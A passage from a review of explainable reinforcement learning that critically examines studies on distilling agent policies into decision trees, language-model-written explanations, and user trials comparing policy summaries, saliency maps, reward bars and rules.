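The simplest method is to record what a good agent does and fit a decision tree to the recording. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) tests this on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The recorded agent scored the maximum of 500, but the tree averaged 66.3. A good agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so the recording probably contained few examples of how to rescue a falling one, which the tree would have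 needed after even a small mistake.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this problem in an algorithm called VIPER:

1. Let the network play, and record each state with the action the network takes.
2. Fit a decision tree to the records.
3. Let the tree play. Record the states it reaches, but label each one with the action the network would have taken there.
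4. Add these records to the earlier ones, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

An older method, DAgger, already worked like this. VIPER's addition is to give each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

V(s) is the expected total reward when the network acts from state s, and min Q(s,a) is the Q-value of the worst action in that state. States with larger weights appear more often in the tree's training data. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight is the same as the importance score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips.

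### Why matching most decisions isn't enough

The following example is adapted from one of Bastani and colleagues' proofs. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor. Nineteen steps to the left there is a side door worth 100 points, and just past it a staircase, where the robot falls and gets nothing. Nineteen steps to the right there is an exit worth 99 points. The network walks left and takes the side door. Here are two possible surrogates:

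| Surrogate | Decisions that match the network's | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always go left | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 20 (5%) | 99 |

The first surrogate copies the network perfectly until it reaches the door, then walks past the door and falls. The second does the opposite of what the network would do at every step until it reaches the exit, where only one move is possible.

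A wrong step in the corridor does little harm because the robot can turn round, but if it misses the door, it fails the task. VIPER therefore gives little weight to steps in the corridor and a lot to the step at the door. A decision tree that only checks whether the robot is at the door would be enough to reproduce the network's route.

Bastani and colleagues also prove more generally that, with the weights, the limit they can guarantee on lost reward grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided that the surrogate is accurate in the critical states. With DAgger, that limit may grow with the square of the length. The proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER itself comes from experiments.

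### How large does the tree have to be?

In one experiment, the researchers distilled a network that played the video game Pong into decision trees. The trees received numbers such as the ball's position and speed instead of the picture on the screen. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both questions and final answers as nodes.

| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
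| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER's trees are much smaller, but gaining the last point still takes a tree six times as large. Even the 127-node tree has 63 questions, while seven clauses were too many for players of the Island Game. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. A tree of reasonable size may also be unable to copy some networks well, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that the resulting trees perform badly.

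A small tree can also have faults that the network doesn't. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree got a perfect score in tests, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position from which the tree could miss the ball, although the original network didn't fail there. The researchers added one question to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses. Such proofs are a good reason to use a tree even if nobody reads it.

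Another approach is to grow a large tree and then prune it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, started with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the final answers at the ends of the branches. Their most successful method removes the parts that the agent visits least, then lets the pruned tree play to see whether it still earns enough. If it doesn't, the method tries removing fewer parts at a time. This check is essential because a rarely visited part may be crucial, like the door in the corridor. The minimum acceptable reward is:

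R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, and the researchers set the permitted drop Δ to 10, the floor Φ to 160 and the ceiling Γ to 190. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182, and no later tree may earn less than 160. The ceiling caps the requirement at 190, so one lucky score of 230 would not raise it to 220.

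The table shows some of the results for Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. Pruning may have removed branches that fitted chance patterns in the training data, which is how Ringer and Tokic explain similar improvements in another task. But rewards varied from game to game, with standard deviations of 91 to 158 in these rows, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On harder tasks, even the unpruned trees did much worse than the networks. For a simulated two-legged walker, the network averaged 3,917 points and the full tree 1,815.

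The number of leaves is only a proxy for how easily people can understand a tree. Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses running time and memory instead, which also avoids the expense of testing people.

### Games with many inputs and actions

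Trees are hardest to read when the inputs have no obvious meaning, as with the pixels of a video game. SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao, worked for simple tasks with two actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extended it to Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and Road Runner, which has 18.

The method reduces each screen to 16 numbers, called features. It then computes a Shapley value for each feature, which is the feature's average effect on the network's output over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. It groups the states by these values into one cluster per action, finds a state on the border between each pair of clusters, and labels that state with the network's action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which make 36 pairs, so its tree was trained on only 36 examples.

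Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) dropped this selection in *ReShap*, fitting surrogates to all the decisions a network made in 1,000 games and using Shapley values only as an additional explanation. *ReShap* omits VIPER's step of letting the surrogate play and then recording what the network would do in the states the surrogate reaches.

The table shows the reward that two kinds of surrogate earned, as a share of the network's reward. Logistic regression scores each action by adding up weighted features. DQN, PPO and A2C are the learning algorithms used to train the networks.

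| Game and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% |

The A2C networks for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner took the same action in every state, so a decision tree with one leaf copied them perfectly.

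For the DQN network in Lunar Lander, the tree matched 78.0% of decisions but earned less than half the reward. Logistic regression matched only 73.0% but earned nearly twice as much as the network. That makes it a promising replacement for the network, but it can mislead people who want to understand the network, because it performs so much better. Qian, Guo and Zhao treat reward as their main measure and fidelity as secondary, which suits replacing a network better than understanding it.

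### What did 50 people learn from a tree?

The ReShap researchers also tested whether people could use a tree. They showed 50 people a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and four game states, and asked which action the tree would give for each. They recorded the answers and response times, and asked people to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The paper charts the results but gives no overall accuracy figure.

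In one question, feature 2 was 6,187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6,892.513. These values fit the tree that Qian and Zhao had published earlier, where the answer takes three comparisons:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? Yes.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? Yes.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? Yes, so the action is number 7.

People could answer this correctly without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is or what the features mean, and the researchers acknowledge that the features have no explicit meaning. The test therefore measures whether people can follow a tree, not whether they understand why the agent acts as it does.

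Participants probably saw the earlier tree rather than the one printed in the ReShap paper, because the printed tree begins with feature 13 and none of the four questions gives a value for that feature. ReShap's printed trees also show only the first three levels of trees that are already simplifications, while the reported rewards come from the full trees.

Someone who always follows a tree correctly will predict the network's output only when the tree and the network agree, which might be 78% of the time. If they misread one answer in ten, their accuracy falls to about 70%, not counting mistakes that happen to match the network's output. Only a forward-simulation test with a comparison group could show whether the tree helps people predict the network. The ReShap study had no comparison group, and neither did an earlier version with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

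The hotel-review trial did have a comparison group, but studying a word-counting surrogate didn't significantly improve people's predictions of the network.

### Are trees easier to understand than networks?

Ringer and Tokic write that studies with people have consistently found decision trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite a 2014 position paper by Freitas and an essay by Lipton, neither of which is an experiment comparing trees with neural policies. Other researchers even cite Lipton's essay for the observation that a small network may be easier to interpret than a very large tree. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) called the advantage of tree policies unclear because the work it reviewed lacked experiments with people.

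*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence for the claim than the works cited for it. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. For each model, they first calculated its yes-or-no answer for one input, then said what the answer would be after a small change to the input.

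| Model | First answer correct | Answer after the change correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Guessing would have given 50% in the first two columns. The tree's advantage over the network is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But these models sorted invented data into two classes and didn't control an agent. The formats also differed, since people saw the tree as a flowchart and the network as pages of arithmetic.

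Silva and colleagues compared policies, but with only 15 people. Participants predicted what each of three policies (a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network) would do in five cart-pole states. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network and rated both more highly, but the paper doesn't report how many predictions were right. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up on it.

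Neither trial found an advantage for networks, so the claim is probably right about small models that people work through by hand. But one large trial of classifiers and one small trial of policies are not enough evidence to say "consistently".

The size of the models also complicates the comparison. Slack and colleagues found that people made more mistakes with trees as the number of operations rose, and that they couldn't reliably work through the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree in the trial needed that many, so the networks may have been difficult because of the amount of calculation rather than the type of model. In contrast, Slack and colleagues summarise six earlier experiments with 900 people, in which more complex rule sets slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

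Being able to work out a single answer is also little evidence that someone understands a whole policy. In an example from Slack and colleagues, following a tree down ten levels takes 32 operations. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has ten levels, so a person could trace any one of its decisions in about 32 operations and still not know how the agent generally behaves.

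## Does it help to have a language model write the explanation?

A language model can describe a long program, a recording of play or a table of scores in a few paragraphs of plain English. Researchers have tried this with learned rules, agents and neural networks. It spares people from reading code or watching recordings, but they then rely on the language model's description of the system, which can leave things out or get them wrong.

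### Turning rules into paragraphs

The explanations in the Island Game trial were fixed sentences with gaps to fill in, such as "You select this territory and obtain 2 pairs". An expert has to write new sentences of this kind for every task. The 2025 paper *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tried to hand this job to language models. It taught people to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Here is a small invented circuit:

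```
                     +--> gate 2 --(C)--+
battery --> gate 1 --+                  +--> gate 4 --> lightbulb
                     +--> gate 3 -------+
```

Exactly one gate is faulty, so the bulb is off. A gate passes on power only if every cable leading into it carries power. In test C, a person supplies extra power to the upper branch between gates 2 and 4, so gate 4 gets power from that branch whether or not gate 2 works. If the bulb comes on, gate 2 is faulty and gate 1 must be working, because gate 3 also depends on gate 1. If the bulb stays off, the fault is in gate 1, 3 or 4. A good test divides the gates that could be faulty as evenly as possible.

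The researchers produced their explanations like this:

1. Hopper, an ILP system, learns the strategy in five steps, each from a single circuit. It first invents a predicate that holds when all the power leaving a gate has to pass through a given point on its way to the bulb. For C, this is true only of gate 2. Later predicates use this one to divide the gates into two groups, count them and pick the test with the most even split.
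2. Two language models that specialise in code, Qwen2.5 Coder and StarCoder V2, each describe the rules in plain English.
3. A model that specialises in reasoning, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combines the descriptions into one explanation and makes up a friendlier name for each predicate, such as "Group Size Calculator".
4. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a third model, o3-mini, each score the explanation from 1 to 10.

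Experts still had to make the final choice. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter of the texts and chose one for each of three lessons, putting correctness ahead of the scores. For the second lesson, other high-scoring texts left out how the gates were connected, which is the point of the strategy.

### What did 144 people learn?

The trial compared 40 people who learned by themselves, 62 who read the generated texts and 42 who read short texts by an expert. Everyone took the three lessons, which covered finding the gates that power only one bulb, dividing the gates after a test, and comparing two ways of searching. They then chose the best first test in five problems about circuits, five about blocked water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems call for the same strategy as the circuit problems, so they tested whether people could apply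 it in a new setting.

The kind of lesson made no significant difference to scores on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). With groups of this size, the trial would usually detect a benefit from the generated texts only if it were larger than about half a standard deviation, so a small benefit remains possible. Readers of either kind of text also saw highlights on the diagrams that the self-learners didn't, but the text and highlights together had no detectable effect.

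In a subgroup analysis of the 56 people who started well, those who read the expert's texts did better on circuits than those who learned by themselves (p = 0.046, d = 1.08, a difference of about one standard deviation) and than those who read the generated texts (d = 0.97). People who started well and read the generated texts did not do significantly better than those who learned by themselves (p = 0.75).

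This evidence for the expert's texts is fairly weak. If the good starters were spread evenly, only about 16 read the expert's texts and about 16 learned by themselves, so the true difference could be anywhere from a third of a standard deviation to nearly two. The researchers also identified good starters by their score on the first trial, which seems to have come after the lessons, so the explanations may have influenced who counted as a good starter. On lists, the expert's texts helped good starters who spent longer reading, but on pipes they helped those who read quickly, and only on the harder problems. With so many ways to divide people up, some differences like these will appear by chance.

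### Too long, or wrong?

The researchers' explanation is that the generated texts were too long for the task, in line with the cognitive window. For the third lesson, the expert used 38 words to tell readers to work out the two groups for each test, then choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated text has about 320 words. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider" and two more imaginary tools, explains how to use them, and gives several overlapping reasons why an even split is best.

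But the generated text for the second lesson also seems to contain a mistake. It says that if test C succeeds, the gates that get power only from C are certainly working. No gate in the circuit above fits this description, because gate 4 also gets power from gate 3. A reader would conclude that any gate might still be faulty, when only gate 2 could be. The expert's text instead describes gates whose outgoing cables all lead to the test point, which correctly identifies gate 2. In a circuit that forms a single line, both texts give the same two groups, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. The researchers had selected the generated text as correct, and its wording is loose enough to allow other readings. Still, the lesson included a circuit with a bypass like this one, so the expert's texts may have worked better because they were right rather than because they were short.

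The judges were poor at spotting such mistakes. DeepSeek R1 wrote one text without seeing the learned rules, and in it advised readers to count the gates before and after each test point along the path to the bulb. In the example, a reader who did this would count gate 1 as a suspect after a successful test at C, although gate 3's branch proves that gate 1 works. DeepSeek R1 gave its own text an 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it a 6, and o3-mini, which the researchers had included as a neutral judge, gave it a 9.

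The judges were also told to reward depth, creativity and level of detail, while the writers were told to be concise, so it is unsurprising that the judges scored the pipeline's texts above the old fixed sentences for the Island Game and for merge sort. Those sentences were written to go with pictures, which the judges apparently couldn't see. Yet the sentences about winning in two moves had improved people's play, so a text can be useful even if these judges give it a low score. The judges used the expert's circuit texts as model answers, and the paper reports no scores for those texts, so the judges never directly compared the expert's texts with the generated ones that people read.

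How much detail helps may depend on the reader. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added text written by a language model to charts from SHAP, a feature attribution method based on Shapley values. Laypeople found the charts easier to understand with text, especially text tailored to the situation. Experts could already read the charts, saw little difference between tailored and generic text, and preferred short interpretations. These findings come from ratings rather than tests of what people learned.

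### Describing an agent in words

*From Actions to Words* calls its method SySLLM. It describes an agent's whole policy in text instead of on film, and works as follows:

1. The agent plays a number of games. At every step, a simple program writes down what the agent can see, such as a locked door ahead and a key to the left, and what it does next.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads these notes along with the rewards and writes a summary of the agent's behaviour. If the notes are too long to read at once, it summarises them in batches and then summarises the summaries.
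3. The model writes several versions. Another model turns each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method computes the average list. It keeps the version whose distance from this average is in the middle of the range, so the final text is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

To check the generated summaries, the researchers asked graduate students with reinforcement learning experience to watch two minutes of each agent's play and write their own summaries. Across eight agents, the generated summaries covered 84% of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students also accepted about 84% of the points in the generated summaries, but they all rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls in its path and in neighbouring squares.

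The students' agreement is a fairly lenient test of fidelity. One agent chose every action at random in a survival game called Crafter. Its summary described its behaviour as predictable and criticised it for failing to learn from past failures. The students accepted 93% of this summary's points, a higher share than for any other agent. They may have rejected those particular claims, and an agent that acts at random does look consistently bad at the game. But a claim can match what observers see in a short video and still be wrong about how the agent chooses its actions.

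Readers may not notice this difference. One participant in the user study liked the text because it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. GPT-4 Turbo had no access to the agent's network, only to notes on what the agent saw and did. It had more evidence than someone watching a short film, but it still had to guess the reasons. Admoni (2026), who is also lead author on the SySLLM paper, warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to judge whether it matches the agent's behaviour.

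The 2026 conference version of that paper reports the same user study results. People clearly preferred the text to the HIGHLIGHTS film but were not significantly better at matching agents when they used it. On one of the three matching questions, about an agent that could see only a few squares around it, people with text were nevertheless significantly more confident than people with films.

The matching task may have understated any difference between text and film. Before it began, every participant had watched two minutes of one agent's play and seen both a text and a film about that agent. The same agent appeared again in the task, so someone in the text group could have recognised it from the earlier film, and vice versa.

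*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of generating hypotheses about how agents behave. Human raters gave the highest scores to the hypotheses that a language model had written, but these did worst in a later test of usefulness, where 21% produced a significant result.

### Putting a network's answer into words

A language model can put a neural network's feature attributions into words. If the network is itself a language model, it can also explain its own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared these two kinds of explanation in June 2026. Three small language models read a passage and answered a question about it. The paper then used the counterfactual test described earlier, with GPT-5-mini, another language model, in place of human participants. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second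 question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer.

The table shows how many more of the 1,204 answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly with each explanation, in percentage points averaged over the three models.

| Explanation | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own reasoning, written before its answer | +21.5 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed phrase | +13.8 |
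| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.6 |
| The model's own justification, written after its answer | +3.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +2.1 |
| The most influential word alone | −0.3 |

Rewriting the quoted sentence to be more fluent removed most of its benefit. In one example, the quoted sentence gave two dates and the rewrite kept only one. Details irrelevant to the original question may have been what GPT-5-mini needed to answer the next one.

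The gains may be a poor measure of how well the explanations convey a model's behaviour. GPT-5-mini's published instructions include both questions and the model's original answer, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage would therefore give GPT-5-mini text it otherwise lacks. In one case, without an explanation, it guessed that the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded in 1890. When given the model's reasoning, which showed that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

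Two further results support this interpretation. For Llama 3, one of the models, quoting a random sentence and saying that the model relied on it raised accuracy by about 4.5 points, although the explanation was probably false. Quoting the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, so the choice of sentence did matter. Llama 3's reasoning also raised accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5-mini had to predict the other two models, and by 24.0 points when it had to predict Llama 3 itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question, not about Llama 3. A person who could read the passage might gain much less.

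Trials with people have found smaller effects. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions before and after reading the model's explanation of its answer to a related question. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The paper reports no significance test, and a change this small could well be due to chance. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

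Explanations helped when they stated a general criterion that also answered the new question, but they sometimes misled people with a plausible detail that didn't answer it. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations written by a language model help people make decisions. The 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain amount. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its reasons, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons did not significantly affect participants' accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the prediction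 more often when it came with neutral reasons than when it came alone (p = 0.03), and much of this increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong.

Some evidence also favours text. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues in which people read stories that a language model had written from SHAP scores. On an objective test, these people generally understood the explained model's reasoning much better than people who saw the scores. A language model may therefore help by translating an explanation that most people can't read, even if it adds little to one they can already follow.

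### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Researchers often use language models in place of human readers, either to rate an explanation or to make predictions with it. The circuit trial showed the risk of relying on ratings. Predictions test an explanation more directly, but they can overstate what people learn from it.

In the study with 28 volunteers, explanations improved one language model's predictions by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The comparison is inexact because the models' figures cover explanations from three systems, while people saw only GPT-4's. The models could also decline to guess, which was apparently scored as a wrong answer, so they may have gained partly by guessing more often once they had an explanation. They were also poor at imitating individual people. A model's yes-or-no prediction matched the person's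 in only about 60% of cases, with or without explanations, and random guessing would match in half.

The size of the effect also depends on which model does the predicting. When DeepSeek R1 replaced GPT-5-mini in the reading test, the gain from quoting Llama 3's most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. Llama 3's own reasoning helped both models most, so a language model may be better at ranking very different explanations than at estimating how much each one helps.

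One reason for the gap between models and people is that a model may already be able to do what the explanation is supposed to teach. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), participants had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text. A language model simulating a participant was right 76.4% of the time with ordinary explanations, while people were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing.

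### Would newer language models do better?

The trials with circuits, agents and GPT-4's answers used language models from 2025 or earlier to write the explanations, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A current model would probably misread circuits and invent details about agents less often. The results are therefore weak evidence about how accurate generated explanations are now.

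These results are better evidence about readers, who still have limited time and memory. Marusich and colleagues gave newer models the same instructions for writing reasons. The new texts were similar enough to the old ones, on measures such as wording, that the researchers didn't expect people to respond very differently, though they haven't tested this. A stronger model told to be deep and detailed could still write 320 words when 38 would be enough.

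Training a model on how people respond may help more. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* built a simulator from real people's decisions and used it to train the model that wrote the explanations. The table shows how often people then correctly identified who had written a text.

| What people saw | Human-written texts | AI-generated texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
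| The text alone | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| The text and an ordinary explanation (five kinds) | 59.9% to 63.3% | Never above 50% |
| The text and an explanation trained on human decisions | 66.7% | 60.8% |

The trained explanations improved accuracy on both human and AI writing, so they did more than make people favour one answer. But people could read an explanation of each text while they judged it, so the results don't show that they would be better at recognising AI writing once the explanations were taken away.

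## What have trials found that set kinds of explanation side by side?

Most trials have compared one kind of explanation with none, or with a weaker version of the same kind. A few have given people different kinds of explanation of the same machine and asked everyone the same questions. These trials provide the most direct evidence on which kind works better, but their explanations often also differed in other ways.

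### Well-chosen moments or saliency maps?

*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, by Huber, Weitz and colleagues, reports a 2021 trial that combined policy summaries with saliency maps. The researchers trained three Pac-Man agents. One earned the game's normal points, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points when a ghost caught it. They recruited 133 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them a film of five moments from each agent's play. About half saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the rest saw moments drawn at random. About half of each group also saw a green saliency map over the film.

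People first selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent. They gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones. They then watched pairs of agents and chose the better player in each pair.

| What people saw | Score for picking objects | Better player chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
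| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing the moments well raised the object score both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). It also helped people choose the better player, but this effect was significant only without maps (p = 0.014). People who saw random moments without maps did little better than guessing.

The maps didn't significantly improve either score. With random moments they may have done harm, since the object score fell by half. The researchers tested only for an improvement (p = 0.965), and a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035. With important moments the maps may have helped, since people who saw them wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies (p = 0.088), mainly because they noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man.

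Most people seem to have ignored the maps, and fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting. In pilot studies, some people misread highlights all over the screen as a sign that the agent was good because it was considering more information, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. The maps also moved with the film, which made them hard to follow.

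The object test probably favoured the films. The researchers decided which objects were correct based largely on what they had rewarded each agent for, and a film of an agent chasing power pills makes its goal obvious. A map shows which pixels the network relies on, and these may not be the pixels of the object the agent is pursuing.

No group saw saliency maps alone, because each map is drawn over a moment of play that someone has to choose. Huber and colleagues point out that researchers testing local explanations make this choice without saying so. A saliency map may therefore look useful in one trial and useless in another because the researchers chose different moments.

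### Splitting the reward into parts

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two trials with a similar design but a different local explanation. Reward decomposition splits an agent's Q-value, the total reward it expects from an action, into one part for each kind of reward:

Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + …

In one of the trials, a car on a motorway could earn rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and being in the right-hand lane. Suppose it expects the following (the numbers are invented):

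| Action | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go faster | 9 | 30 | 6 | 45 |
| Move right | 14 | 8 | 20 | 42 |

The car goes faster because 45 is more than 42. Only the parts of these totals, which participants saw as coloured bars, show that the reward for speed decided the choice.

Reward decomposition, unlike a saliency map, is built into the agent. The network has a separate output for each kind of reward, and the agent adds these outputs to choose its action. The bars therefore match what the agent computes, although its reward predictions may be wrong.

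The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the motorway and 159 for Pac-Man. People saw either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without bars, and judged which of two rewards each agent favoured, if either. In both trials, people who saw bars did significantly better than those who didn't. Without bars, important moments helped more than random ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002), but not on the motorway. With bars, showing important moments instead of random ones made no significant difference overall.

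One question was especially hard because the car's priorities were close, with 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars and important moments judged the car's priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random moments, 26% for a film of important moments and 18% for a film of random ones. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The films may have misled people because a car rewarded for speeding up has to change lanes to overtake, which makes changing lanes look like a priority.

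These results don't show that bars are generally better than films. The conditions also differed in format, since people with bars saw still pictures and the others saw short videos. The bars display almost exactly what people were asked about, and the researchers concede that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Pac-Man, the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, the same kind of numbers that the bars show. Asking people to predict what the agent would do next might have given a different result.

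### Reward bars or saliency maps?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 students to predict an agent's actions. None had taken a course in AI or were studying computer science. The students watched the agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects on a map. At each of 14 points, they predicted its target and then saw what it did. At this stage, one group also saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

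The researchers gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas in these descriptions, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, and made small adjustments for extra insights and mistakes. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a difference of about 23 points. This doesn't establish that both explanations are necessary, because with about 31 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit from either one alone. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than people who didn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence that maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

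The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which may explain part of the bars' benefit. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen bars. If half the students saw bars, those students gained an average advantage of about ten points from this idea alone.

The bars also showed that the agent had learned to expect large penalties for hitting its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy, which would have been hard to see from its play. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen bars. The researchers also credit the maps with helping people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but this evidence is weak, because ten of the 15 people who mentioned it had seen maps, when seven or eight would be expected by chance.

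Better descriptions didn't consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved as the game went on, although everyone saw more of the agent's decisions. At three of the 14 points, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. At one of these points, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Someone without explanations could guess this simple pattern, while some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen.

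*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of the same trial that includes mental effort. People who saw bars, with or without maps, found the work more demanding than people who saw only maps did (p = 0.007). People who saw both took more extra time than bars alone and maps alone added together. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

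### Rules, examples and other formats

None of these trials tested rules. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples, using an imaginary system that advised people with diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. A rule-based explanation might be that the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would advise a normal dose above 30. An example-based explanation described a similar day when the same advice had proved correct and a dissimilar day when other advice had. The researchers wrote both kinds of explanation, so the trial tested rules as a way of explaining, not the output of a symbolic learner.

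In the first experiment, 45 people without diabetes studied 18 situations with rules, examples or no explanation. They then predicted the advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. People who saw rules were much better at naming the factor (p < 0.001), but the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they predicted the advice (p = 0.264). People with rules also felt they understood the system better than people with no explanation, but this feeling didn't correlate with correct predictions (r = −0.007).

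One reason people could name the right factor and still not predict the advice better is that the situations were fairly intuitive. Even people without explanations named the right factor nearly 70% of the time. Another reason is that each rule they saw covered a single decision. The whole system had only six rules, such as advising less insulin before more than 17 minutes of exercise, but participants had to piece them together from 18 separate explanations. Students in the trials of learned rules saw the complete program, so this result is weak evidence against rules of that kind.

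The second experiment, with 45 other people, used a system that was right two thirds of the time. People followed its advice more often when it came with examples (p < 0.001) or rules (p = 0.049), including when it was wrong. The result for rules depends on leaving out one person who rarely followed the advice. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's decisions, but with about 15 people per group, either experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

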